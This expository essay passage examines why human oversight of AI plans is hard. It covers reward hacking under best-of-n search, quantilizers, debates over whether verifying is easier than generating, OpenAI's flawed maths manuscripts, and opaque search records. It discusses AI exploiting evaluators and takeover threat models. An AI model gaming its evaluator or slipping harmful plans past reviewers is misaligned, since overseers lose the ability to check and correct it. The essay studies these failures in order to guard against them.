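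Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score from best-of-n followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence, α sets how fast the gains begin, and β sets how soon they reverse. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain is 0.76 for 10 candidates, peaks at 0.83 for about 43, and drops to 0.40 for 10,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to get higher scores instead of choosing among its answers, followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also fits methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, so the decline is not limited to one technique. However, Gao and colleagues measured agreement with another model, not with people, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)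 notes that they gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with two opposing effects. More candidates make a very good answer more likely, but they also bring in rare answers that the evaluator may misjudge. Up to a constant, the possible loss from these misjudgments is √(Nε²), where N is the number of candidates and ε² is the evaluator's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. If an evaluator is exactly right about 9,999 answers in 10,000 and off by one point on the other, ε² is 0.0001, so the possible loss, ignoring the constant, is 0.1 points with 100 candidates and 1 point with 10,000. An evaluator can therefore do very well in tests on typical plans and still be unsafe for choosing among many candidates.

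They tested this on mathematics and chemistry questions, drawing about 20,000 answers to each from several small language models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they compared the top-scoring of 8,192 answers from the model Phi-3-Mini with a single answer. Using the weakest of four reward models to choose the answer lowered accuracy by 5.6%. The other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. On this evidence, very large searches can work well with a good evaluator, although a wrong answer to a school problem is a much simpler failure than a harmful plan.

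Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked how much damage a small fault at the top of the ranking can do. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the evaluator's faults, and "inference-time" means this happens while the system is choosing an answer, not during training. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the evaluator reliable except among its highest-scoring answers, where higher scores went to worse answers. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a method that favored high scores less strongly gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, which always picks the top-scoring answer, starting from around 50 candidates. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to come from that top 5%. The chance is 40% with 10 candidates and 92% with 50.

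In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to score 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. In some of these runs, true reward peaked and then fell. They call the theorem behind their work the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but it proves only that, under its assumptions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-n draws more candidates, so it may also keep rising throughout.

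The experiment closest to a plan with physical consequences used a simulated robot arm. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short movements at a time. An evaluator predicted the result of each movement and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then introduced errors into the evaluator, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or exaggerating how strongly the arm would respond. They ran each of 60 cases ten times and counted a run as safe only if the robot finished its task without breaking a constraint, such as staying clear of a person's hand.

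| Across all 60 cases | Finished safely | Broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed evaluator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect evaluator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, even the flawed evaluators were better than none, but they achieved only about half of the possible gain in safe completion and a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. In some groups of tasks, more search made results worse. When the robot worked near people and the evaluator exaggerated the arm's response, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups because they showed the effect strongly, so they are not typical.

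They also tested a rule that rejected every movement the evaluator predicted to be unsafe, using the same saved decisions with different numbers of candidates. The rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. The evaluator had predicted that all of these movements would be safe. An overseer who saw only the winner and its predicted result would therefore have had no warning, even if the approval screen had included the evaluator's safety forecast.

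### Turner's argument against searching for the highest rating

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner concludes more broadly that developers should not build agents that search for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he considered a system that grades every possible outcome and picks the best one. He thought that only "a very small set of objective functions" would lead it to a non-catastrophic outcome.

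His later essays discuss the design of the agent rather than the choice of objective. Suppose developers want an agent to make diamonds, and they build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a smart person would expect from each plan. An agent that searches for the highest prediction has the goal of getting a high prediction, not of making diamonds. A plan that misleads the evaluator into predicting a trillion diamonds serves that goal better than a plan that would actually make a thousand. A stronger search will find more such misleading plans, so the evaluator would have to be right about every plan the search can reach, including those that best exploit its weaknesses.

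Turner would prefer agents whose values influence which plans they think of. A person who wants to be rich does not usually look for ways to convince herself that she already is, even though she uses her own judgement to compare plans. She does not want to fool that judgement, so it does not have to withstand every trick.

Critics have replied that accurate evaluations would be enough, or that developers can keep the agent away from plans the evaluator cannot judge. Both replies make safety depend on something the agent has no reason to preserve. If the restriction fails, the agent will take advantage of the failure. Another objection is that an agent in an unfamiliar situation, with nobody to imitate and no chance to practise, has to compare imagined futures using a learned estimate of how good they are. Turner's preferred agent would need such an estimate too, so it may still contain an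 evaluator, only hidden. Go programs, which plan by searching with a learned evaluation and play extremely well, support the critics less than they seem to. The rules of Go settle who won each game, so training repeatedly corrects the evaluation. By contrast, a company cannot tell whether a migration plan was wise until it has carried it out, and sometimes not even then.

Turner's argument is strongest for a search that can reach almost any plan. Picking the best of 100 drafts from an ordinary language model is a much narrower search, because most of the drafts resemble things people would write. The argument applies more strongly if the agent knows how the evaluator works and writes its drafts to suit it. Plans that exploit the evaluator might then make up a large share of the pool instead of one in 10,000, and keeping n small would offer little protection.

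### Stopping early and trusting high scores less

The easiest remedy is to generate fewer candidates, which lowers the chance that a harmful plan enters the pool and wins. But it also lowers the winner's true value. In the bell-curve example, stopping at 100 candidates instead of 10,000 reduces that value from 2.7 to 1.8.

Knowing where to stop is harder. Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by comparing the evaluator's scores with true scores on a sample of answers, so they first need true scores from people or a more expensive evaluator. Yano and colleagues' method doesn't need true scores. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the evaluator's scores, assumes that the higher one belongs to correct answers, and stops before the estimated crossover. That assumption fails in the most worrying case, where harmful plans form a group that scores higher than ordinary good plans. Huang and colleagues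 warn that the right stopping point may be impossible to know, especially for individual tasks.

A system can also keep a large pool of plans without always choosing the one that scored best. In soft best-of-n, each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to e^(λ × score), so a small λ makes the choice nearly random and a large λ makes it nearly identical to best-of-n. Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates. When the evaluator underestimated the arm's response, a well-chosen λ raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The improvement was much smaller when the evaluator misplaced objects, and no single λ was best for every kind of error.

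Huang and colleagues instead penalise uncertainty. Their method limits how much more likely selection can make an answer than it was in the model's ordinary output, because they consider scores for rare answers the least trustworthy. It rejects candidates that score below a cut-off and gives each of the others a chance proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. With four candidates scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a moderate penalty, the chances are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty, the guaranteed quality of the choice does not decline as the pool grows. On GSM8K, the method gained 0.9% with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n lost 5.6%. With the two best reward models, it gained slightly less than best-of-n (12.0% instead of 12.1%, and 12.4% instead of 13.1%). These figures use the best penalty for each case, which a developer would have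 to find by tuning, and many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. On the same school problems, accuracy kept improving as the pool grew, while with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. The paper criticises an earlier method for rejecting better answers just because they were slightly unusual, but any penalty for unfamiliarity carries some of that risk. In the migration, the plan that writes every order to both databases for a week might be the least familiar of the three drafts and also the easiest to undo.

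### Choosing at random from the top fraction

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule with a guarantee that holds even if the evaluator is badly wrong. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected value, and picks one at random from a top fraction. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), if that fraction is the top 10%, the expected harm from the chosen action is at most 10 times that of an action drawn from the base distribution. For the top 1%, it is at most 100 times.

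The proof uses the fact that choosing from the top 10% makes an action at most 10 times as likely as before. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the quantilizer picks a harmful one at most once in 1,000 searches, even if the evaluator always ranks it first. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it makes any plan at most n times as likely. The two approaches can therefore be compared using the earlier examples, assuming the harmful plan always gets the top score.

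| Rule | Average true value of a harmless choice | Chance of choosing the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| Random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Best of 100 | 1.8 | 1% |
| Random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 1% |
| Best of 10,000 | 2.7 | 63% |

In this example, a company that generated only 100 candidates and took the best would get nearly the same result as one that generated 10,000 and chose at random from the top 1%, using a hundredth of the computing. Most of the protection comes from limiting how strongly the system selects for high scores, which generating fewer candidates also does. Either way, the company gives up about a third of the value that the best of 10,000 would offer if no harmful plan existed.

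The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If a language model's ordinary drafts contain one harmful plan in 100, a choice from the top 1% could be harmful every time. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. It is also unclear how to train a model to behave this way by itself. One commenter on a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought considers that an open problem.

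The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice has a 1% chance of being harmful, an agent that makes 100 independent choices has a 63% chance of making at least one harmful one, the same risk as a single search through 10,000 candidates. A company that runs thousands of agents would have to select from a much larger top fraction to keep the total risk low, and would lose more of the benefit of searching.

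## Is checking a plan easier than finding one?

An overseer who could reliably check the winning plan could let the agent search without limits and judge only the result. Some tasks do allow this. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but anyone who has them can prove it in a split second by multiplying. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike similarly says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a person can judge whether a reported software bug is real much more easily than she can find it.

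But checking a plan can mean several things. The head of IT may want to know whether the migration will finish by Monday with every record intact, whether it will do unacceptable harm along the way, and whether the agent discarded a better or safer plan. An agent can sometimes prove in a few lines that its plan works, but have no way to prove that the plan avoids unacceptable harm or that it didn't discard a better one.

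### A schedule to check by hand

Suppose the migration includes five copying jobs that take 11, 8, 7, 4 and 2 hours. The company has two identical servers, each server runs one job at a time, and no job can be split between them. The work has to finish within 18 hours. The agent proposes running the 11-hour and 4-hour jobs on one server and the other three on the second. To check that this plan meets the deadline, a reviewer only has to confirm that every job appears once and add up the hours for each server. The servers finish after 15 and 17 hours, so the plan works.

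Showing that no other schedule would finish sooner is harder. The jobs total 32 hours, so finishing in 16 would require exactly 16 hours of work on each server. The server with the 11-hour job would need another five hours, and no combination of 8, 7, 4 and 2 makes five. The agent's schedule is therefore the fastest possible. This proof is short because the problem is small and the numbers are convenient. Without the shortcut, a reviewer could check all 16 ways of dividing five jobs between two servers, but there are about 550 billion ways of dividing 40 jobs.

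Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Is there a schedule that finishes within 17 hours?" is in NP because the schedule itself is the proof. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Does every schedule take longer than 16 hours?" is in coNP because a single 16-hour schedule would show that the answer is no. But if the answer is yes, there may be no proof much shorter than a check of every alternative. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in coNP have no short proofs of "yes", though nobody has proved it.

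A claim that no better plan exists is at least easy to refute once someone finds one, so some researchers hope to test such claims through debates between AI systems.

The head of IT rarely needs the fastest plan. If 17 hours is soon enough, missing a 16-hour schedule does little harm, but missing a safer plan could do much more. If the agent saved every candidate it finished, a program could search them for plans that keep the old database, but it could not search the many more that the agent ruled out by pruning.

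The claim that a plan does no unacceptable harm is also a claim about every case, where the cases are the plan's effects. A reviewer can refute it by finding one bad effect but can't prove it by listing good ones. If the head of IT can name the harm in advance, such as deleting anything from the old database, a program may be able to check the plan's commands for it. The program can't check for a harm that nobody has thought of. For example, the server with the 11-hour job might also send out the company's invoices, and the copying might slow it so much that no invoices go out until Monday. A reviewer would not discover this by adding up the hours correctly.

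### Plans that people could not have thought of

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people will be unable to check the plans of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than they are in whatever field it works in. Such a system would search options that people never consider, so nobody could review them all. Its outputs would affect a world that people only partly understand, so reading them would not show whether the consequences were good. And people would want its help with the hardest problems because it knew things they did not. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than people in that field.

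He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they do not know. They could still build it and feel the cold air, which would show that it works but not that it is harmless. Even engineers who understood air conditioners used certain refrigerants for about 40 years before chemists warned in 1974 that these could destroy the ozone layer.

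Some machines are hard to understand, but that doesn't support a conclusion as strong as Yudkowsky's. He thinks somebody will have to use AGI for a "pivotal act", one big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI, and that no plan for such an act could be both good enough and checkable by people. He also expects a system that wants to deceive people to choose its visible outputs accordingly. His claims depend on how far ahead of people the system is, and on whether people need one enormous plan from it.

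His colleague Rob Bensinger reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the system wants to deceive anyone. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Whatever its goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, and people are made of useful resources and can get in the way.

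If Bensinger is right, knowing that an ambitious plan works would be a reason to worry about it. Suppose that 99 out of 100 plans that achieve a goal are dangerous, and that a reviewer rejects 90% of the dangerous ones and approves all the safe ones. Out of 100 plans, she would approve about ten dangerous ones and one safe one. If only one plan in 100 were dangerous, the same reviewer would approve about 1,000 safe plans for every dangerous one. Her skill is the same in both cases, so the share of approved plans that are safe depends heavily on where the plans come from.

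Bensinger expects current methods to produce systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the work of brilliant people. Training on human writing does not reassure him, because a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without resembling a cloud. But his forecast is about systems that can do superhumanly ambitious work, and nobody has sampled such systems' plans to test it. It gives little reason to expect most workable plans for a database migration to be dangerous, since people carry out migrations themselves and language models draft migration plans much as people would.

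### The case for checking in research and engineering

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity, but thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano cites experience in research and development, where he says verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

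Defenders of the view that checking is easier than finding have given many examples. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists found it much easier to confirm that general relativity explains their observations than it would have been to invent the theory. Testing a new graphics chip is far easier than designing and building it. In all of these cases, besides inspecting the finished product, the reviewer can run experiments, ask for a clear explanation, and insist that the maker supply good tests.

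*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares discovering true claims about a program's behaviour with checking claims that somebody has already supplied. It formalizes the common belief that discovering them is harder and proves it within a general model of computation. An agent that has to state what its plan guarantees, and why, therefore takes over a hard part of the reviewer's job.

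Christiano also doubts that reviewers will have to judge the single enormous plan Yudkowsky imagines. He expects the first AI systems with a very large impact to do big projects by combining many smaller tasks, each with quicker feedback. They could make the world safer by speeding up alignment research or demonstrating the dangers of other systems, without any single decisive act. Reviewers would then mostly judge experiments and modest proposals, and could learn from their mistakes. This may be a better reason for optimism than the general rule about verification, because it does not require people to understand a plan far beyond them. But small steps can combine badly. Each copying job in the migration could be harmless by itself, but together they could stop the invoices.

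### When checking is harder

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people believe that checking is easier because they generalise from a biased sample, the problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

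A reviewer does not have to be able to check every possible program. If she asks for one that halts and can't follow what she gets, she can send it back and ask for something simpler. The head of IT could likewise reject any migration plan that comes without an explanation she can check. She would lose some good plans that are hard to explain, but that may be acceptable.

This answer is weaker when somebody is trying to fool her, because a plan that looks simple may contain a trick, and she has to catch every trick that matters. The selection effect can also produce plans that look better than they are, even if nobody intends it. Peer review doesn't have to catch every error, because science can usually survive a bad paper. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map without neighbouring regions matching. Mathematicians generally accepted it for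 eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a hole that someone points out. Optimists conclude that AI systems could point out the holes. Critics answer that fixing every confirmed hole never establishes that none are left, which is what the user wanted to know. Similarly, in the scheduling problem, finding a faster schedule would settle whether the proposed one is the fastest, but failing to find one would not.

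Wentworth also argues that in many fields the hard part is knowing what to ask. Someone who hires a programmer can see whether the program runs, but may not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it later. In the later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that his expectations about AI differ from Christiano's mostly because they disagree about how easy verification is.

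Neither side has a general proof, and their best examples concern different questions. Christiano's defenders mostly describe finding out whether something works, which people can often do by trying it. Wentworth worries more about faults that nobody is looking for. If a plan cannot be undone, the overseer cannot test it by trying it and is left with the kind of checking that Wentworth is pessimistic about.

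### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to check an AI system's work. Reading a proof does no harm, and a valid proof remains valid even if the system discarded a better one. In October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians a large amount of material to check.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the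 main results also came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits experts. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate because it counts only problems noticed within about two days.

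The proof checker Lean should catch a sign error that breaks an argument, unless the formal version states a different theorem from the manuscript. A mathematician who has a Lean proof can therefore skip checking most of the steps. She still has to check that the definitions mean what they should and that the formal theorem matches the claim, and to decide whether the result matters. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to follow the whole argument. In February, OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and described their correctness as "hard to establish without expert review".

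If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of these results had no Lean proof. If an expert needs a week to check each one, checking them all would take more than four years of work, though they took an average of three hours each to produce. Christiano's rule could still hold here, because it compares finding and checking by the same worker, and a mathematician might need a decade to find a proof that she can check in a week. But when a fast machine finds the results and people check them, checking can still take far longer than finding.

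The first readers had trouble deciding where to start. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes a mathematician who was overwhelmed just going through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a formal proof. Melissa Lee, another mathematician, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about a favourite problem. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

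Computers can take over more of this work. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours developing an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. If that ratio is typical, machine-checking adds only about a fifth to the time. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Doing so would have amounted to following the rule of sending back any work that lacks a proof the reviewer can check, with the machine doing the work of making the proof checkable.

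A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the idea is new, so even a machine-checked proof can give a false impression of what an AI system achieved. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean versions of the proofs (Willison, 2026). OpenAI initially described the problems as having seen no progress for at least a decade, but experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

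### Which plans resemble a machine-checked proof?

A plan comes closest to a proof in Lean when people can write down everything they require of it and a program can test each requirement. Timetables and delivery routes with fixed limits are often like this, and so are parts of the migration. A program can compare every customer record in the two databases, and the head of IT can trust the comparison without knowing how the agent copied the records.

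For most other plans, the hard part is writing down the requirements. Stating exactly what a piece of software should do, in a form that a computer can check, can take as much work as writing the software. People also have to think of everything that matters. If the head of IT forgot about the invoices when she read the plan, she would probably have forgotten them when she wrote the requirements too.

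A plan to enter a new market or reorganise a hospital ward is more like a manuscript without a Lean proof, and in some ways harder to judge. Experts can in principle settle whether a proof is correct by reading it closely enough, but they can't settle how customers or nurses will react to a change just by reading the plan. Mistakes are also harder to undo. OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts with a note explaining the gap, but a company may be unable to recover customer records that a migration has deleted.

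The overseer can make up for some of this by choosing plans she can check as they run. For example, the migration plan that writes every new order to both databases for a week lets the company compare the two every day and keep using the old one if they disagree. The head of IT would not have to foresee every fault or know what else the agent had discarded. She would still have to decide at the end of the week whether to switch off the old database, but she would have seven days of evidence that she could not have got from reading the plan.

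## Why is a complete record of a search hard to understand?

If the company has no safe way to try a plan, the head of IT might hope that the record of the search will show why the agent chose it. Chess programs are a good test of that hope. A chess program can store every position it examined, how often it returned to each one and what score it gave. These numbers are the calculation itself, so their accuracy is not in doubt. If a complete record were enough for people to understand a choice in practice, they would be able to understand the chess program's choice of move from these numbers.

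### A search with twelve simulations

Suppose a program playing White considers three moves: capturing a pawn, retreating its queen and advancing a pawn. It picks which move to explore next using the same tree-search formula as before, Q + c√(ln N / n), with c = 0.5. Each simulation ends at a position the program has not yet examined. A neural network scores that position from 0 (a certain loss for White) to 1 (a certain win).

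| Move | Simulations | Scores, in order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | 4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Retreat the queen | 6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Advance a pawn | 2 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35 |

After twelve simulations the program plays the move it has explored most, so it retreats the queen.

The main reason the program retreated the queen is in the record of the capture, a move it rejected. The retreat's six scores are steady, but they don't explain the choice, because the capture's first two scores, 0.8 and 0.7, were better. In the capture's third simulation, Black replied with a knight check and the score fell to 0.2. The fourth simulation followed the same reply one move further and ended at 0.1. If those two simulations had also scored 0.8 and 0.7, the capture would have averaged 0.75 and the program would have played it, even though the positions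 after the retreat would have been no worse.

That reason is still incomplete. The knight check explains why the program preferred the retreat to the capture, but not why it preferred the retreat to the pawn advance. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) draws on psychological research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and points out that a search needs a different explanation for each alternative. With 30 legal moves, the program's choice has 29 alternatives. The full reason for that choice is a comparison across the branches of all 30 moves, and no single passage of the record contains it.

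The averages don't contain it either. The capture's average of 0.45 combines two good positions with two bad ones and isn't close to any of the four scores. A reader who saw only the average would think the capture was a mediocre move, when it is a strong move with one serious flaw.

Anyone who plays chess could find that flaw in a table of twelve scores. A larger search is harder to understand because of the length of the record, a lack of words for what happens in a branch, scores that come without reasons, and assumptions that every branch shares.

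### Volume

A program that examines 50,000 positions a second and searches for a minute stores three million positions. A person who reviewed one position a second for eight hours a day would need 104 days to go through them.

Software can filter the record, for example by listing the replies that lowered a move's score the most. But the relevant part alone can be too long to read. To show that the capture fails, Black needs a good answer to every move White might make after the knight check. If White has 30 possible moves at each turn, a demonstration that covers three of White's turns has 30³ = 27,000 lines of play. A strong player would use her judgement of chess to dismiss most of them at a glance, but the head of IT may have no such judgement about ten-step migrations.

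Philosophers of mathematics had a similar problem with the four-colour theorem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could read this proof through and follow it as a whole, so anyone who accepted it was relying partly on a kind of experiment. Critics replied that this was a limit of human ability and didn't make the proof any less of a proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof-checking program had verified from start to finish, which left little room to doubt the theorem but didn't make the cases any easier to take in.

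An overseer can accept that outcome when she only needs correctness. But the correctness of a search record is rarely in dispute, since the program did examine those positions and compute those scores. She wants to know whether the plan is good, and checking the arithmetic would not tell her that.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all the elements of it that matter for justifying its result. By this definition, a process can be opaque even if nobody hides any of it, and it can be opaque to one person but not to another. But practical understanding requires less knowledge than this. A driver can tell when her brakes are failing without knowing everything that justifies her trust in them. Similarly, an overseer can understand a search well enough for practical purposes even if it is opaque in Humphreys's sense.

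### Words for what happens in a branch

People don't need to read all 27,000 endings if a short summary covers them. "The knight check wins White's queen" is enough because chess players already know that a knight can attack two pieces at once. Weld and Bansal raise the general problem when they ask, "how does one succinctly and abstractly summarize a complete search subtree?" The branch after the queen's retreat might contain a million positions in which White's pieces are slightly better placed, each in a different way. "White improves her position" would be an accurate summary of most of them, but it would give the reader almost no information.

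Weld and Bansal consider a system intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing its input would change its output. This test distinguishes the two summaries. Someone who knows about the knight check can predict that the program would capture the pawn if Black had no knight, but someone who knows only that the retreat improves White's position can't predict when the program would play a different move.

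A longer summary could be more exact but would be harder to follow. Weld and Bansal think ease of understanding and faithfulness almost always conflict, because a complete trace of a complex system is too complicated to understand and any simplification leaves out part of the truth. They also cite findings that show why short summaries are risky. Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer simpler explanations even when a complicated one is more probable, and Derek Koehler found that merely giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true.

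Suppose the migration agent has simulated thousands of runs. Copying in batches finished sooner in most of them, but lost a few records whenever two customers edited the same order. "Batches are faster and almost always safe" is a fair summary, and the head of IT may well approve the plan because of it. She would need to know when records are lost to see that the plan is wrong for a shop whose customers share accounts.

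Weld and Bansal propose letting people question an explanation by asking about a different alternative, requesting more detail or changing the input to see what happens. This would help her if she already suspected that shared accounts could cause trouble, but otherwise she would have no reason to ask. Software that groups similar branches might show her that the failed runs have something in common.

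### Scores without reasons

Even a reader who finds the knight check will eventually reach a position that has a score of 0.1 and no explanation for it. Older chess programs added up points for pieces and other features that their programmers had chosen, so a person could see where a score came from. A neural network learns its own way of scoring, and the record of the search contains only the score it gives each position.

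The company could also record the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examined layers of its network, including one that produces 16,384 numbers for each position. For a search of three million positions, that layer alone would add about 49 billion numbers to the record. The overseer would then have thousands of unexplained numbers for each position instead of one unexplained score.

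An unexplained score matters because a learned evaluator can be accurate for bad reasons. Weld and Bansal describe a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, probably because asthmatic patients survived more often after doctors gave them prompt and aggressive treatment. It would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not had that care. Caruana and colleagues noticed the mistake because they had chosen a simple kind of model that let them examine each factor's effect separately. In a large neural network, good test results could have hidden the same mistake.

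An evaluator of migration plans could go wrong in the same way. Suppose engineers skip the backup only for small, easy migrations. An evaluator trained on past projects might then learn that plans without a backup usually succeed, and give a high score to a plan that skips the backup for a large migration. The record would include the plan's high score but not the faulty inference behind it.

Some evidence suggests that the insides of such networks are less foreign than this implies. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal numbers, although the program had never seen a game between people. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) had less success with the deeper layers of a different program of grandmaster strength. It detected ideas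 such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the program's strong play. Finding a concept in a network also does not prove that the network used it to reach a particular score.

### Assumptions that every branch shares

A planner predicts the result of each action in every branch from the same model of how the world works. Weld and Bansal warn that a formally correct plan can still be disastrous if the model contains an unstated false assumption. They imagine a planner that controls a distant robot. A person could easily spot a mistake in a short list of the robot's actions, but could not keep track of a large search.

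Reading more of the search record may not help a reviewer find this kind of mistake. In the earlier example, five copying jobs have to finish within 18 hours on two servers. The agent's schedule should take 17 hours, and a complete record would contain all 16 ways of dividing the jobs. If every job really takes 20% longer than the agent assumes, because the test copy of the data was on a faster disk, the chosen schedule will take 20.4 hours and miss the deadline. The other 15 will miss it too, because the agent chose the fastest. Comparing the schedules won't reveal the error, because all 16 contain it. The reviewer has a better chance of finding it by asking where the estimated times came from.

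The assumption can do harm without affecting the ranking. Here the agent's choice is still the best of the 16, but the company would have been wrong to begin on Saturday with that deadline.

Chess programs largely avoid this problem because their model is the rules of chess, which are exact. A planner that works on a database, a hospital or a market has to rely on approximations, so a complete record is probably less informative about an ordinary plan than about a chess move, even if the plan's record is much shorter.

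### Seeing a system and governing it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the common idea that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They give the example of an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them, so that anyone looking for wrongdoing has to search hundreds of reams of paper. A search program can leave an overseer in the same position without anyone intending it. Ananny and Crawford also observe that exposing a problem achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what they learn.

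Some writers on AI governance now go further and claim that an AI can be readable without being governable. They usually make this claim about language models that give fluent reasons for their decisions. Those reasons are themselves generated text, and nobody can be sure that they match the computation behind the decision. The chess program supports a version of the claim that doesn't depend on this worry, because its record is accurate and a person who reads it may still be unable to judge the move.

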